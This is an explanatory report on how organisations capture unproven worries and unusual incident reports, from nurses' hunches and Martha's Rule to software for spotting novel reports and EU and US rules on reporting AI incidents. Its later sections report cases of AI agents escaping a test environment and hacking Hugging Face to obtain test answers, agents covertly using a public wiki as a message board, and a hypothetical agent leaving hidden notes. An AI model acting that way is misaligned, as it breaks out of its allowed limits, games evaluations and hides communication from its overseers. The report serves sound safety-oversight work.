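The sociologist Ron Westrum described in the early 1980s how ridicule can keep strange events hidden. Witnesses expect disbelief, so they tell only their family and friends. Experts therefore receive few reports and conclude that the event is very rare or doesn't happen, which gives them a reason to disbelieve the next witness. If 100 pilots a year see something strange and five report it, an official who receives only those five reports may think it reasonable to dismiss them.

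Westrum also wrote about the fallacy of centrality, in which experts assume that if something important were happening in their field, they would already know about it. His best example was child abuse. In 1946 a radiologist described six infants with unexplained broken bones and bleeding around the brain, but most doctors did not believe parents would do such things and thought they would know if parents did. About fifteen years later, a survey of hospitals and district attorneys in the United States found 749 cases.

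The example shows that disbelief can hide something real and common, but not every unbelievable report is true. Reports of unexplained objects may contain very little that is new. In September 2023 a panel of 16 experts advised NASA on how to study such objects, and found no evidence that any of them came from beyond Earth. The panel also reanalysed a well-known navy video in which an object appears to race over the ocean. It calculated that the object was moving at about 40 miles per hour, which the wind could explain.

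The panel nevertheless thought that stigma was almost certainly causing data to be lost, though it didn't estimate how much. Some of its members had received online abuse for taking part. Pilots also had no standard federal system for civilian reports, and FAA guidance told people to contact the police or private organisations. The panel suggested using the aviation reporting system that NASA already runs, which would give such reports a respectable place to go and experienced people to read them.

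### A different remedy for each reason

A pilot who has flown too low, a nurse at the end of a double shift, a doctor whose last report went unanswered and an engineer who only has a feeling that something is off may all stay silent for different reasons. An organisation that treats their silence as one problem will probably choose a remedy that works for only some of them.

Protecting people from punishment, or promising to remove names, addresses the fear of blame. A shorter form that is easy to find saves time. Replying shows people that somebody read their report and may persuade them that the next one is worth the trouble. These measures do little for people who fear seeming unreasonable. They need to know that a suspicion is enough and that being wrong will not count against them, and schemes that openly invite worries are meant to assure them of this.

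These remedies can also conflict. A tick-box form is quick to fill in, but it leaves a hesitant reporter no room to explain the hesitation. Once a system deletes the reporter's name, nobody can send a personal reply. A reply of "no fault found" might satisfy a busy doctor but confirm the fears of one who lacks confidence. Martin and colleagues found that the procedures for treating an accused colleague fairly also deter people who have only a vague concern.

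Training has the strongest evidence of any remedy. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which workshops and lectures increased the number of drug reaction reports, but the effect faded, so they recommend repeating the sessions. They also cite studies in which payments or electronic reporting tools increased reporting. The higher totals don't show whether the additional reports included doubtful suspicions or only obvious reactions that people had been too busy to report. The reviewers saw little change in professionals' attitudes since 2009. The evidence is weaker still for patients. Costa and colleagues mention a review of 28 studies of ways to increase reporting, only one of which was aimed at patients.

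The US armed forces provide more direct evidence on whether reducing ridicule helps. In 2019 the navy introduced a standard procedure for pilots to report unexplained objects, and the air force followed in 2020. By early 2021 the government had 144 reports going back to 2004, most of them from the previous two years. By the end of August 2022 it had 510, including 119 older ones that had only just come to light. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed the increase partly to reduced stigma and partly to a better understanding of the possible danger. Wide publicity and a growing number of drones may also have contributed, and there was no comparison group of pilots without the new procedure. Analysts initially judged that more than half of the 366 reports added since the first count described balloons, drones or airborne clutter such as birds and plastic bags.

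## Are unproven worries worth collecting?

When the US armed forces invited pilots to report what they could not explain, many of the reports described balloons and drones. Asking for hunches is worth the effort only if enough of them turn out to be right and some come before instruments would have shown the same thing. Hospitals are a good place to test both conditions, because a nurse who worries about a patient usually learns within a day or so whether the patient got worse.

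Most hospital wards watch for decline with an early warning score, calculated from vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. When the score passes a threshold, staff call a doctor or a rapid response team of specialists who come to the bedside. Many hospitals also let nurses call simply because they are worried, although *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is not always clear what worry means here.

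### Worry while the vital signs look normal

*Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies and found seven in which nurses had worried before the vital signs worsened. Most of this research looked at past cases, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may wrongly remember having felt uneasy.

The review sorted the reasons for worry under ten headings, from changes in breathing to "knowing without a rationale". Most of the 13 qualitative studies of how nurses recognise trouble mentioned this last kind of worry, but none of the five studies of actual emergency calls did. Those calls were about symptoms such as breathlessness, chest pain and fever. Perhaps nurses wait to call until they can name a symptom, or whoever writes up the call records the symptom but not the feeling. Someone who read only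 the call records would conclude that nurses never act on a gut feeling.

The next step was to have nurses record their worry before anyone knew the outcome. Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing early signs of deterioration*, did this on three surgical wards of a teaching hospital. Every shift, nurses noted whether they were worried and which of nine signs they saw, including agitation, pain and a recovery not going as expected. Of 3,522 patients, 97 had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care and five died unexpectedly. In some of these 102 patients, vital signs had barely changed. Nurses had expressed worry about this group significantly more often than about patients who had no such event.

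However, worry alone scored lower than the early warning score in these patients, at 0.81 against 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining the vital signs with what the nurses had noted raised the figure to 0.91, so the nurses' judgement added information that the measurements lacked.

*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) gives a rough idea of how often worries are false alarms. Over a year on three surgical wards, vital signs were normal in 18,727 of 46,571 sets of measurements, and nurses were worried in 605 (3%) of those normal cases. They called the doctor about 62 of the 605, and more than half of those calls led to treatment or other action that the patient needed. So fewer than half of the worries that led to a call were false alarms. If none of the patients in the other 543 cases needed anything, only about one worry in 20 was justified. The study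 could not determine whether relying on worry leads to too many calls.

### The Mayo Clinic's worry factor

In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the United States to rate their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift, and again whenever their view changed. A 0 or 1 meant the patient was not getting worse, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry or certainty that the patient was. The ratings stayed out of the medical record. Nurses returned 93% of the forms, which covered 3,185 patients over 31,159 shifts.

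How often the nurses were right depends heavily on what counts as being right.

| Alarm | What counted as being right | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 3 or 4, or a 2 with a request for a bedside visit | At least two of three reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating | 77% |
| A score of 3 or 4 | A call to the rapid response team within 24 hours | 37% |
| A score of 3 or 4 | A transfer to intensive care, per patient-day | 2.6% |

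The first figure comes from 492 alarms, of which the reviewers confirmed 380. The reviewers did not know the nurse's score, but they judged each alarm after the event, from a case summary and the patient's record. The second figure is partly circular, because a worried nurse may be the one who calls the team. The third understates how often the alarms were right, because an alarm counts as false if a doctor then treats the patient and the patient recovers on the ward.

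Even 2.6% is far above the ordinary risk of a transfer, which was 0.15% per patient-day. The link between the two is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common an alarm is before a transfer with how common it is otherwise. For a score of 3 or 4 the ratio was 17.8. Multiplying the ordinary odds of a transfer by this ratio gives the new odds:

(0.0015/0.9985) × 17.8 ≈ 0.027, which is a probability of about 2.6%.

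A score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4 and a risk of 5.8%. By the rule for when a suspicion is worth reporting, checking every patient with a 3 or 4 makes sense if one useful early warning of a transfer is worth more than about 37 wasted visits (0.974/0.026), which seems an easy decision for a hospital.

The Mayo study did not test whether worry came before abnormal vital signs. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that the nurses' ratings predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores do, and infer that the nurses were using more than vital signs. This is plausible, but that comparison is across different hospitals and patients. On the Dutch wards, where both methods covered the same patients, vital signs did slightly better than the nurses' worry.

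It is also unclear how much the rating depended on which nurse gave it. A second, senior nurse rated the patient in 611 cases, and the two agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. But about 98% of all ratings at the start of a shift were 0 or 1, and two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would agree about 96% of the time. On the full five-point scale, the nurses agreed 70% of the time, against about 63% by chance. The comparison is rough, because the senior nurses may have rated a more worrying group of patients, in which case chance agreement would have been lower.

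A high score did not guarantee a bedside visit either. When a nurse's rating rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other senior clinician in 98% of cases, but that person came in only 43%.

### Martha's Rule

England has a national scheme that relies on the worries of people with no clinical training. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills developed sepsis in a London hospital after a bicycle accident. Her parents repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse, but staff did not act. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

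Under the rule named after her, staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, families and staff who think nobody is responding to their concerns can also call a dedicated number to get an urgent review from a different team. The scheme began at 143 hospital sites in May 2024 and expanded to the rest from April 2025, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*.

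Reilly (2026), in *HSE engages with NHS on ‘Martha’s Rule’*, gives the figures from September 2024 to June 2026.

| | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 17,490 | 100% |
| Patient was acutely deteriorating | 5,299 | 30% |
| Led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward | 685 | 4% |
| Led to another change in treatment | 2,489 | 14% |

If the only purpose of the calls is to catch patients who are rapidly getting worse, 70% were false alarms. Many of these were still useful. There were 4,642 calls about a different clinical concern, such as a delayed investigation, and 4,470 about communication, including plans for going home. Staff made 2,353 of the calls, and 59% of those concerned acute deterioration, compared with about 26% of the calls from patients and families. Staff can read the charts and have seen many more sick patients, but they may also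 call only when they are fairly sure.

From June 2025 to June 2026, 3,144 of the calls about acute deterioration had an early warning score recorded before the call. In 82% of them, the score would not have triggered a review. Yet of the calls in that 82%, 13% led to a transfer and 56% to another change in treatment.

When an early warning score triggers, a team comes, so the family has less reason to call. The calls therefore come mainly from patients whose scores were low, even if the scores work well for everyone else, so 82% is not the share of deteriorating patients that the scores miss. Even without a call, a nurse might have noticed the problem an hour later, or the doctor might have changed the treatment on the next round.

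The scheme may well be saving lives, as NHS England takes the early evidence to suggest, but these figures can't show how many. They cover only what happened after people called, not how many of the same changes doctors would have made anyway or how many patients deteriorated without anyone calling. Estimating the number of patients saved would require a comparison with similar patients in hospitals without the rule, which none of these figures provides. The trend is also hard to interpret, because hospitals kept joining and NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) warns against comparing its reports with earlier ones.

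Because the rule started gradually, late hospitals could have served as controls for early ones. But the first sites all had critical care outreach teams available day and night, so they already differed from other hospitals. Reilly reports that a three-year national evaluation was announced in June 2026. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the health service plans to extend the rule to every emergency department by March 2028. Most of the expansion will probably be over before the evaluation's results arrive.

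Critics whom Reilly quotes also worry that calls about discharge or communication take outreach teams away from unstable patients. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse describes a similar local service that for years received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with a genuine worry about a patient. The nurse says wider publicity has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The scheme may also miss some of the people who need it, since black patients account for a smaller share of the deterioration calls than of hospital care.

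### Turning a hunch into data

A nurse's sense that something is wrong is an interpretive observation, and on an ordinary incident form the nurse would have to give the facts behind it. Nurses using the Mayo form instead recorded the judgement itself as a number, with a date and time. They did not have to defend the number, which probably helped those who would otherwise have been too unsure of themselves to speak up.

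Nurses also had to fill in the form when they had no worries. Researchers needed those ratings to calculate the likelihood ratio, which depends on four counts: worries followed by a transfer, worries not followed by one, and the same two counts for ratings of no worry. A system that collects only worries, as Martha's Rule mostly does, provides just the first two. These are enough to estimate how often a worry is right, but not how many problems occurred without one.

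The researchers then chose an outcome and a time limit, such as a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and checked each rating against it. Researchers can also compare groups of observers this way. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the alarms from first-year nurses and 79% of those from more experienced nurses.

The number leaves out the reason for the worry. A score of 3 could mean grey skin or a strange look in the patient's eyes, and the doctor who gets the call will want to know which. The nine Dutch signs capture part of the reason, but they are another fixed list. A concern field on an AI incident form would likewise need free text beside the number.

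### Hunches without feedback

These accuracy figures don't carry over to people who watch AI systems. Romero-Brufau and colleagues, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explain that people learn to recognise patterns when they see them repeatedly and get rapid, consistent feedback. Nurses see many patients, and a patient they worried about in the morning has often recovered or got worse by the evening. Nurses' higher accuracy after the first year fits this explanation, although those with poor judgement may also have left the job.

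The engineer who found the coding agent's notes may have seen nothing like them before. If the company investigates and finds no hidden communication, either there was none or the investigators looked in the wrong place. There is no clear later event, such as a patient's transfer to intensive care, to settle the question. By the time an answer emerges, the company may have replaced the model, and what the engineer learned about it may not apply to the next one.

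Some hunches about AI can be checked quickly. An engineer who suspects that an agent's change will break a program can run the tests and find out within minutes, and after a few hundred such cases that engineer's suspicions may be quite reliable. But skill at spotting broken code is poor evidence of skill at judging whether agents are passing messages to each other, so a company that tracks how often people's hunches are right should do so separately for each kind of worry.

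When no outcome is available, a company could copy Mayo's review method and have three colleagues judge each report without knowing who sent it. This would show whether other experts share the worry, but not whether the worry is right.

A hunch about AI can be much less reliable than a nurse's hunch about a patient and still be worth checking. If checking takes little effort, a 1% chance of being right can be enough. But a company that never learns how its engineers' worries turned out can't tell whether one in 50 is right, enough to justify checking them, or only one in 5,000.

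## Can software find the reports that fit no category?

A company can check a worry only after someone has noticed the report that contains it. When reports arrive faster than people can read them, software can go through every narrative. But most of the software researchers have built for incident reports sorts them into existing categories, which is a different task from finding a report that fits none of them. *A systematic review of natural language processing for classification tasks* (2019) covered 35 studies, mostly of free text from incident reports or health records. The programs typically sorted cases by type of incident, type of medication error or severity of harm, and they did it well.

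### Why a classifier picks an old category

A classifier is a program that learns from reports people have already coded. It gives a new report a score for each category, and many classifiers then convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, the share of category *i* is

e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₙ)).

Suppose a company's classifier has three categories and scores the engineer's report about the coding agent's notes. "Unexpected file changes" gets 6, "data leak" gets 4 and "unauthorised access" gets 3.5, which the classifier converts into shares of 82%, 11% and 7%. If the report resembled none of the categories and every score were ten points lower, the shares would be the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. The 82% means that "unexpected file changes" fits better than the other two categories, but it may still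 fit badly.

To abstain, the program needs one more possible answer, "unknown". *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025), a survey, describes two ways to add it. The program can classify the report as usual and then reject the result if the report fits the chosen category poorly, or it can remove outliers first and classify only what remains. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) notes that many systems still assume that every text belongs to a known category.

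A classifier trained to recognise "other" reports learns what past ones looked like, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding reports that fit no category. Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, trained a program on Australian reports of ten incident types, such as falls and infections, plus an "others" group drawn from further known types. The program compared categories two at a time, dropping one each time until one remained. On 6,000 reports from a teaching hospital, it recognised 91% of the falls but only 57% of the "others". It put roughly 1,230 of the 2,878 "others" into named categories where they did not belong.

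The program classified reports by the words they contained, regardless of word order. It labelled one report about a deteriorating patient as a medication problem because the narrative included a long list of drugs.

### What language models changed

Language models take account of context, so they make fewer mistakes of that kind. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) gave 200 Swedish incident reports to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models now outperform. In 192 cases (96%), it agreed with two pharmacists on whether the report described a medication error, about as well as the model that labelled the German stroke registry's free text. It agreed with them in 153 cases (76.5%) on which of eight subcategories applied.

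The results depended heavily on the model's instructions. When given examples coded by hospital staff, the model matched the manual codes only about half the time, because more than 500 people had coded the reports inconsistently. The final instructions included rules of thumb that experienced pharmacists used but had never written down.

Krifors and colleagues also designed their system to abstain when its answers varied too much. The model classified each report three times and reviewed its answer each time, which gave six answers. If at least five agreed, the hospital could accept the result, while a 4–2 or 3–3 split would send the report to a person. This is an easy way to find ambiguous reports, much like recording disagreements between human coders. It is less suited to novel reports, because the model could answer "unexpected file changes" all six times if that is the closest option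 on the list.

A more direct approach is to offer the model "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models on exam questions in which "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. Performance fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. In an earlier study that the paper cites, students' average scores also fell, from 61% to 42%, when "none of the above" was correct.

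Further training raised one small model's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none of the above" was a wrong option. A company that trains its software to reject categories more readily should expect it to reject some that fit.

These models are all old, and current ones may handle the option much better. Exam questions also have definite answers, whereas an incident can partly fit a category. The figures are mainly a reason to test a model on reports known to fit no category before relying on it to assign "other".

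### Grouping reports without a list

Software can also group reports without any preset categories. Topic modelling, for example, finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same reports, such as "bed", "floor" and "slipped", and treats each set as a topic. It also estimates how much of each report concerns each topic. *Natural language processing for aviation safety*, which used the method on reports of aircraft that came too close together, describes it as extracting the most recurrent topics. The method is therefore useful for summarising a large collection but poor at finding a problem that only two people have reported.

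The groups that software finds are often familiar. *Extracting Safety-II Factors From an Incident Reporting System by Text Analysis* (Abe, Sato and Nakamura, 2022) applied a related method to 17,231 reports from a Japanese hospital, and the groups included falls, specimens and medication at meals. Asking for more, narrower topics can reveal rarer subjects, but somebody has to look through them. In *Identifying Patient-Reported Care Experiences in Free-Text Survey Comments*, the most detailed model of one survey produced 195 topics, of which 138 appeared in 50 or fewer comments.

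Newer systems compare meaning as well as words. A language model turns each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that reports with similar meanings are close together. A clustering program then looks for groups of nearby reports. The common k-means method starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns every report to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its reports, and repeats both steps until the groups barely change.

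These groups can differ from the official categories. *From free text to clusters of content in health records* grouped health care incident reports by content and found coherent clusters, such as one about radiotherapy, that did not map easily onto the standard categories. But k-means has the same flaw as the classifier, because it puts every report into some cluster. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) used k-means to group the risks that users of language models described, so a risk that only one user noticed would have been put in the nearest group.

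Naming the groups can also lose rare reports. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) points out that a language model asked to invent labels produces different ones when the order of the data changes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a model helped to build a taxonomy of how AI agents miscommunicate. Its instructions were to leave a cluster unlabelled if it was too small to support a label, and later not to keep "tiny one-off labels". This is sensible for a taxonomy used for counting, but anyone looking for new hazards should read the reports these rules leave out.

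### Looking for reports that are far from the rest

Some clustering methods form groups only where reports are dense and label isolated reports "noise". Analysts usually discard the noise, but it is a natural place to look for something new. A program can rank these reports with an outlier score, such as the average distance to a report's nearest neighbours. A report whose three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scores 0.2, while one whose neighbours are at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 scores 0.9, so someone should read the second report first.

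Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026), in *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, tested whether such measurements can predict which outliers are early signs of a new topic. They used two sets of French news articles, on hydrogen energy and climate change, and for each day they grouped all the articles published so far. Some articles fit no group on the day they were published but later became part of a new one. For example, an article about storing hydrogen in German salt caverns came out two weeks before the topic formed a group.

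The researchers trained a program to recognise these early articles from information available on the day of publication. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that were in fact early with the share of early articles the program found. Trained only on older articles, the program scored 0.76 on hydrogen and 0.80 on climate, compared with 0.29 and 0.14 for flagging every article. Nearly all of its predictive power came from the articles' positions on the map. Early articles tended to be far from existing topics, in sparse and uneven areas.

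This is encouraging, but the test was easier than finding a new hazard. It left out articles on which the researchers' 11 embedding models disagreed too much, and about 17% and 8% of the remaining test articles were early ones. News stories also tend to lead to more coverage, whereas a serious hazard might produce a single report before an accident. Zve and colleagues say that the method is for research and isn't ready for monitoring.

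Unusual text is also an unreliable sign of an unusual hazard. A report in another language, or one with a pasted error log, may be far from every other report and still describe a routine fault. If the engineer writes only "odd text file in shared folder", the report will be close to dozens about misplaced files. A novel detail can be a single sentence in an otherwise ordinary report. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes that giving a whole report a topic does not identify the separate safety concepts in it. Scoring each sentence as well as the whole report might help, but it would produce more false alarms.

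### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built Clio, the best-documented system for finding unexpected patterns in how people use AI (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For each conversation, a model answers a question, such as what the user wanted the AI to do, in a short summary without private details. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means. A model then titles each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader headings, which staff can browse.

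Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also found real abuse by grouping requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. A person reading the conversations one at a time could easily have missed the coordination.

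Staff also used Clio to look for harms they had not anticipated, after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned. Tamkin and colleagues do not count the new kinds of harm Clio revealed, and they say it is not useful for rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse. The normal version discards small clusters to protect privacy. The version used for safety investigations keeps them, but one odd conversation can still end up in a large cluster whose title describes the others.

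Another use of Clio would suit incident reports. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings differed from the results of Anthropic's existing safety filters. The filters had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged the combat statistics of characters in Dungeons & Dragons. An incident team could likewise read the reports that a model rates as concerning but that staff have filed under a minor category.

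Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Incident teams can usually read the original narrative, which makes such errors easier to catch.

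Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that rate, processing a year of England's patient safety records would cost about $1,600. Human screening at NASA's rate would cost about $80 million. Most of the expense of using software would come from paying people to read what it flags.

### How many flagged reports would be new?

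In this invented example, a database receives 50,000 reports, of which 10 describe something new. A detector flags 90% of the new reports and 5% of the rest. That comes to 9 new reports and about 2,500 ordinary ones (5% of 49,990).

| What people read | Reports | New ones expected | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50,000 | 10 | 4,167 hours |
| Flagged reports | 2,509 | 9 | 209 hours |
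| A random sample of the same size | 2,509 | 0.5 | 209 hours |

For the same amount of reading, the detector finds 18 times as many new reports as a random sample, which has only about a 40% chance of including even one. But only 0.36% of the flagged reports are new, so someone could read for days without finding any and stop paying attention. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of false alarms from about 2,500 to 500, which would help far more than catching the tenth new report.

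Wang and colleagues saw the same effect with real reports. When they tested their program on equal numbers of reports from four levels of severity, 92% of those it rated as extreme risk were rated correctly. In the teaching hospital's data, only 23 of 5,950 reports were extreme risk. The program found 19 of them but flagged about 280 reports in total, so only 6.8% of the flagged reports were extreme risk. It was still useful, since a hospital can check 280 reports. While examining the program's errors, the researchers also found that people had missed 18 extreme-risk incidents involving deaths.

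Reading a random sample is better suited to finding common problems that the taxonomy lacks. If 500 of the 50,000 reports concern one such problem, a random sample of 250 has a 92% chance of including at least one. An outlier detector could miss them all, because 500 similar reports are close to each other and none looks unusual.

The 90% in the example is also an assumption, and a real company would struggle to check it because the one new report that the detector missed would be among 47,491 that nobody read. A company could instead test the detector on past reports by choosing a hazard it now knows about, removing every report of it after the first few, and seeing whether the software would have flagged those. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* used topic modelling to look back in a similar way at pelvic mesh, a surgical implant whose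 harms were already known. No study described here counts previously unknown hazards that software found in incident reports before people did, so the evidence for these detectors is still indirect.

### When software rewrites the report

A detector can find an odd detail only if the report still contains it, and software increasingly helps to write reports. Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, studied one such tool at Singapore General Hospital. After investigating a fall or a medication incident, a nursing supervisor describes it aloud, following prompts based on WHO's reporting model. The software drafts a structured report and marks anything missing, and the supervisor corrects the draft before filing it.

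Two reviewers compared 75 of these reports with 75 from before the tool. Average completeness rose from 11.8 to 13.6 out of 18. Explanations of why the incident happened improved from 1.00 to 1.33 on a 0–2 scale, while descriptions of what happened were already good. Prompting may therefore help with the main weakness of the Australian patient mix-up reports, which rarely explained the error. However, the supervisors had chosen to use the tool and may already have been more careful writers.

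Quality scores also varied less with the tool, and their standard deviation fell from 0.52 to 0.34. Teo and colleagues warn that standardised writing "may also compress idiosyncratic detail" that reviewers could use. The narrower spread might equally mean fewer bad reports. The tool kept no recordings, so nobody could check which explanation was right by comparing what supervisors said with what the reports contained. For the same reason, the reviewers did not assess accuracy. A hospital could find out by recording a few dozen supervisors, with their consent, and counting the details missing from the reports.

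The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, uses software at a later stage. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to a Claude model twice. The first time, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns categories from fixed taxonomies. The second time, it rates the severity of each harm from the structured list alone. Mylius left out the original commentary at this step because it had contributed to misclassifications. In spot checks, the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points, and disagreement was more common in categories that depend on interpretation.

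Leaving out commentary makes sense for a severity rating, which should not depend on how alarmed a journalist sounded, but an interpretive observation may consist entirely of commentary. The tool does keep a short reason for every decision, which helps people find mistakes, and it rates whether the reports contained enough information to classify. One of the database's other taxonomies also records some doubt, since its coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", according to Sidhu and colleagues.

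Automatic coding also eases the conflict between counting and discovery, because software can apply a revised taxonomy to old reports as well as new ones. Mylius gives this as a main reason for building the tool. A company could then add a category for agents that leave notes for each other and count the earlier cases too.

Software can move old reports into a new category only if the company has kept the original narratives. A summary of the engineer's report might read "agent created unexpected text files in a shared folder". That is accurate, but it leaves out the details the software would need to match the report to the new category.

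## What do today's AI reporting forms ask, and where would an unforeseen observation go?

Software can search only reports someone has sent, and no AI law in Europe or the United States would clearly require anyone to send the engineer's report about the coding agent's notes. These laws mostly require reports of serious harm, and the notes have harmed nobody.

As of December 2026, the main AI reporting laws are in the European Union and a few US states. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test and into other people's systems. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim.

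Some proposals have no legal force. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published 29 criteria for AI incident reports in 2025 as a common benchmark. In the same year, Dixon and Frase proposed components for a mandatory form for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Sidhu and colleagues compare these frameworks and add their own template.

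The table shows where the agent's notes would go under each scheme, assuming the engineer's company develops models powerful enough for these laws to cover.

| Scheme | Who reports | What the threshold leaves out | Where it invites interpretation | Where the agent's notes stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (draft form) | The provider | Events without serious harm | Likely cause | A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system |
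| EU, general-purpose models | The developer | Events without serious harm | Chain of events, root cause | No serious harm |
| California | Developers and the public | Nearly all events without injury or mass damage | Why the event qualifies | No sign of deception or catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Developers | As in California | Little beyond a summary | As in California |
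| OECD criteria | Depends on who adopts them | Events without actual harm | Type of cause, with room to explain | No harm |
| CSET proposal | Companies, with a voluntary route for the public | Events that could not have caused harm | Surrounding context | Nobody knows whether they were a near miss |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Anyone, from developers to third parties | Sets no threshold | Suspected causes | The questions about harm |

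### Which European duties apply now?

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning those built into certain regulated products or used for purposes the law lists as sensitive, such as hiring. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them.

The European Commission published drafts of the form and guidance for high-risk systems in September 2025. Its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), set a 7 November deadline for comments and gave August 2026 as the expected start of the reporting duty. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version since.

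The start date of the Article 73 reporting duty is also now uncertain. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter, so one could argue that the reporting duty began in August 2026 as planned. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and without them Article 73 has little to apply to. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, treats Article 73 as not yet in force.

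The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies, and the Commission has published a separate template for it. Freshfields notes that the draft guidance for high-risk systems does not cover this duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has clarified that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to withhold a report.

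### The four European harms

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that might have led to serious harm, but the final law leaves out these near misses.

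The agent's notes might well count as an incident or malfunction. The draft guidance's examples include "unexpected behaviors", wrong classifications and sharp drops in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But unexpected behaviour is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes, and the notes have led to none.

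A real case resembled the invented one. In 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The agents were using the wiki and several other public sites as an improvised message board. Hennis checked the episode against the four outcomes. Nobody had died, no infrastructure had failed, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights. He thought only harm to property was arguable, and that posts on an abandoned wiki fell well short of it.

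Hennis's reading of the law is hard to fault, though no regulator has ruled on the question. If the law didn't require OpenAI to report thousands of messages on a public website, it wouldn't require a company to report a few notes in its own folders. OpenAI has since begun to publish such cases under its own disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

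Lawyers disagree about whether even a break-in by AI agents counts as a serious incident under EU law. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Fischer and Presta think the EU definition arguably doesn't cover this, because the attack caused none of the four harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

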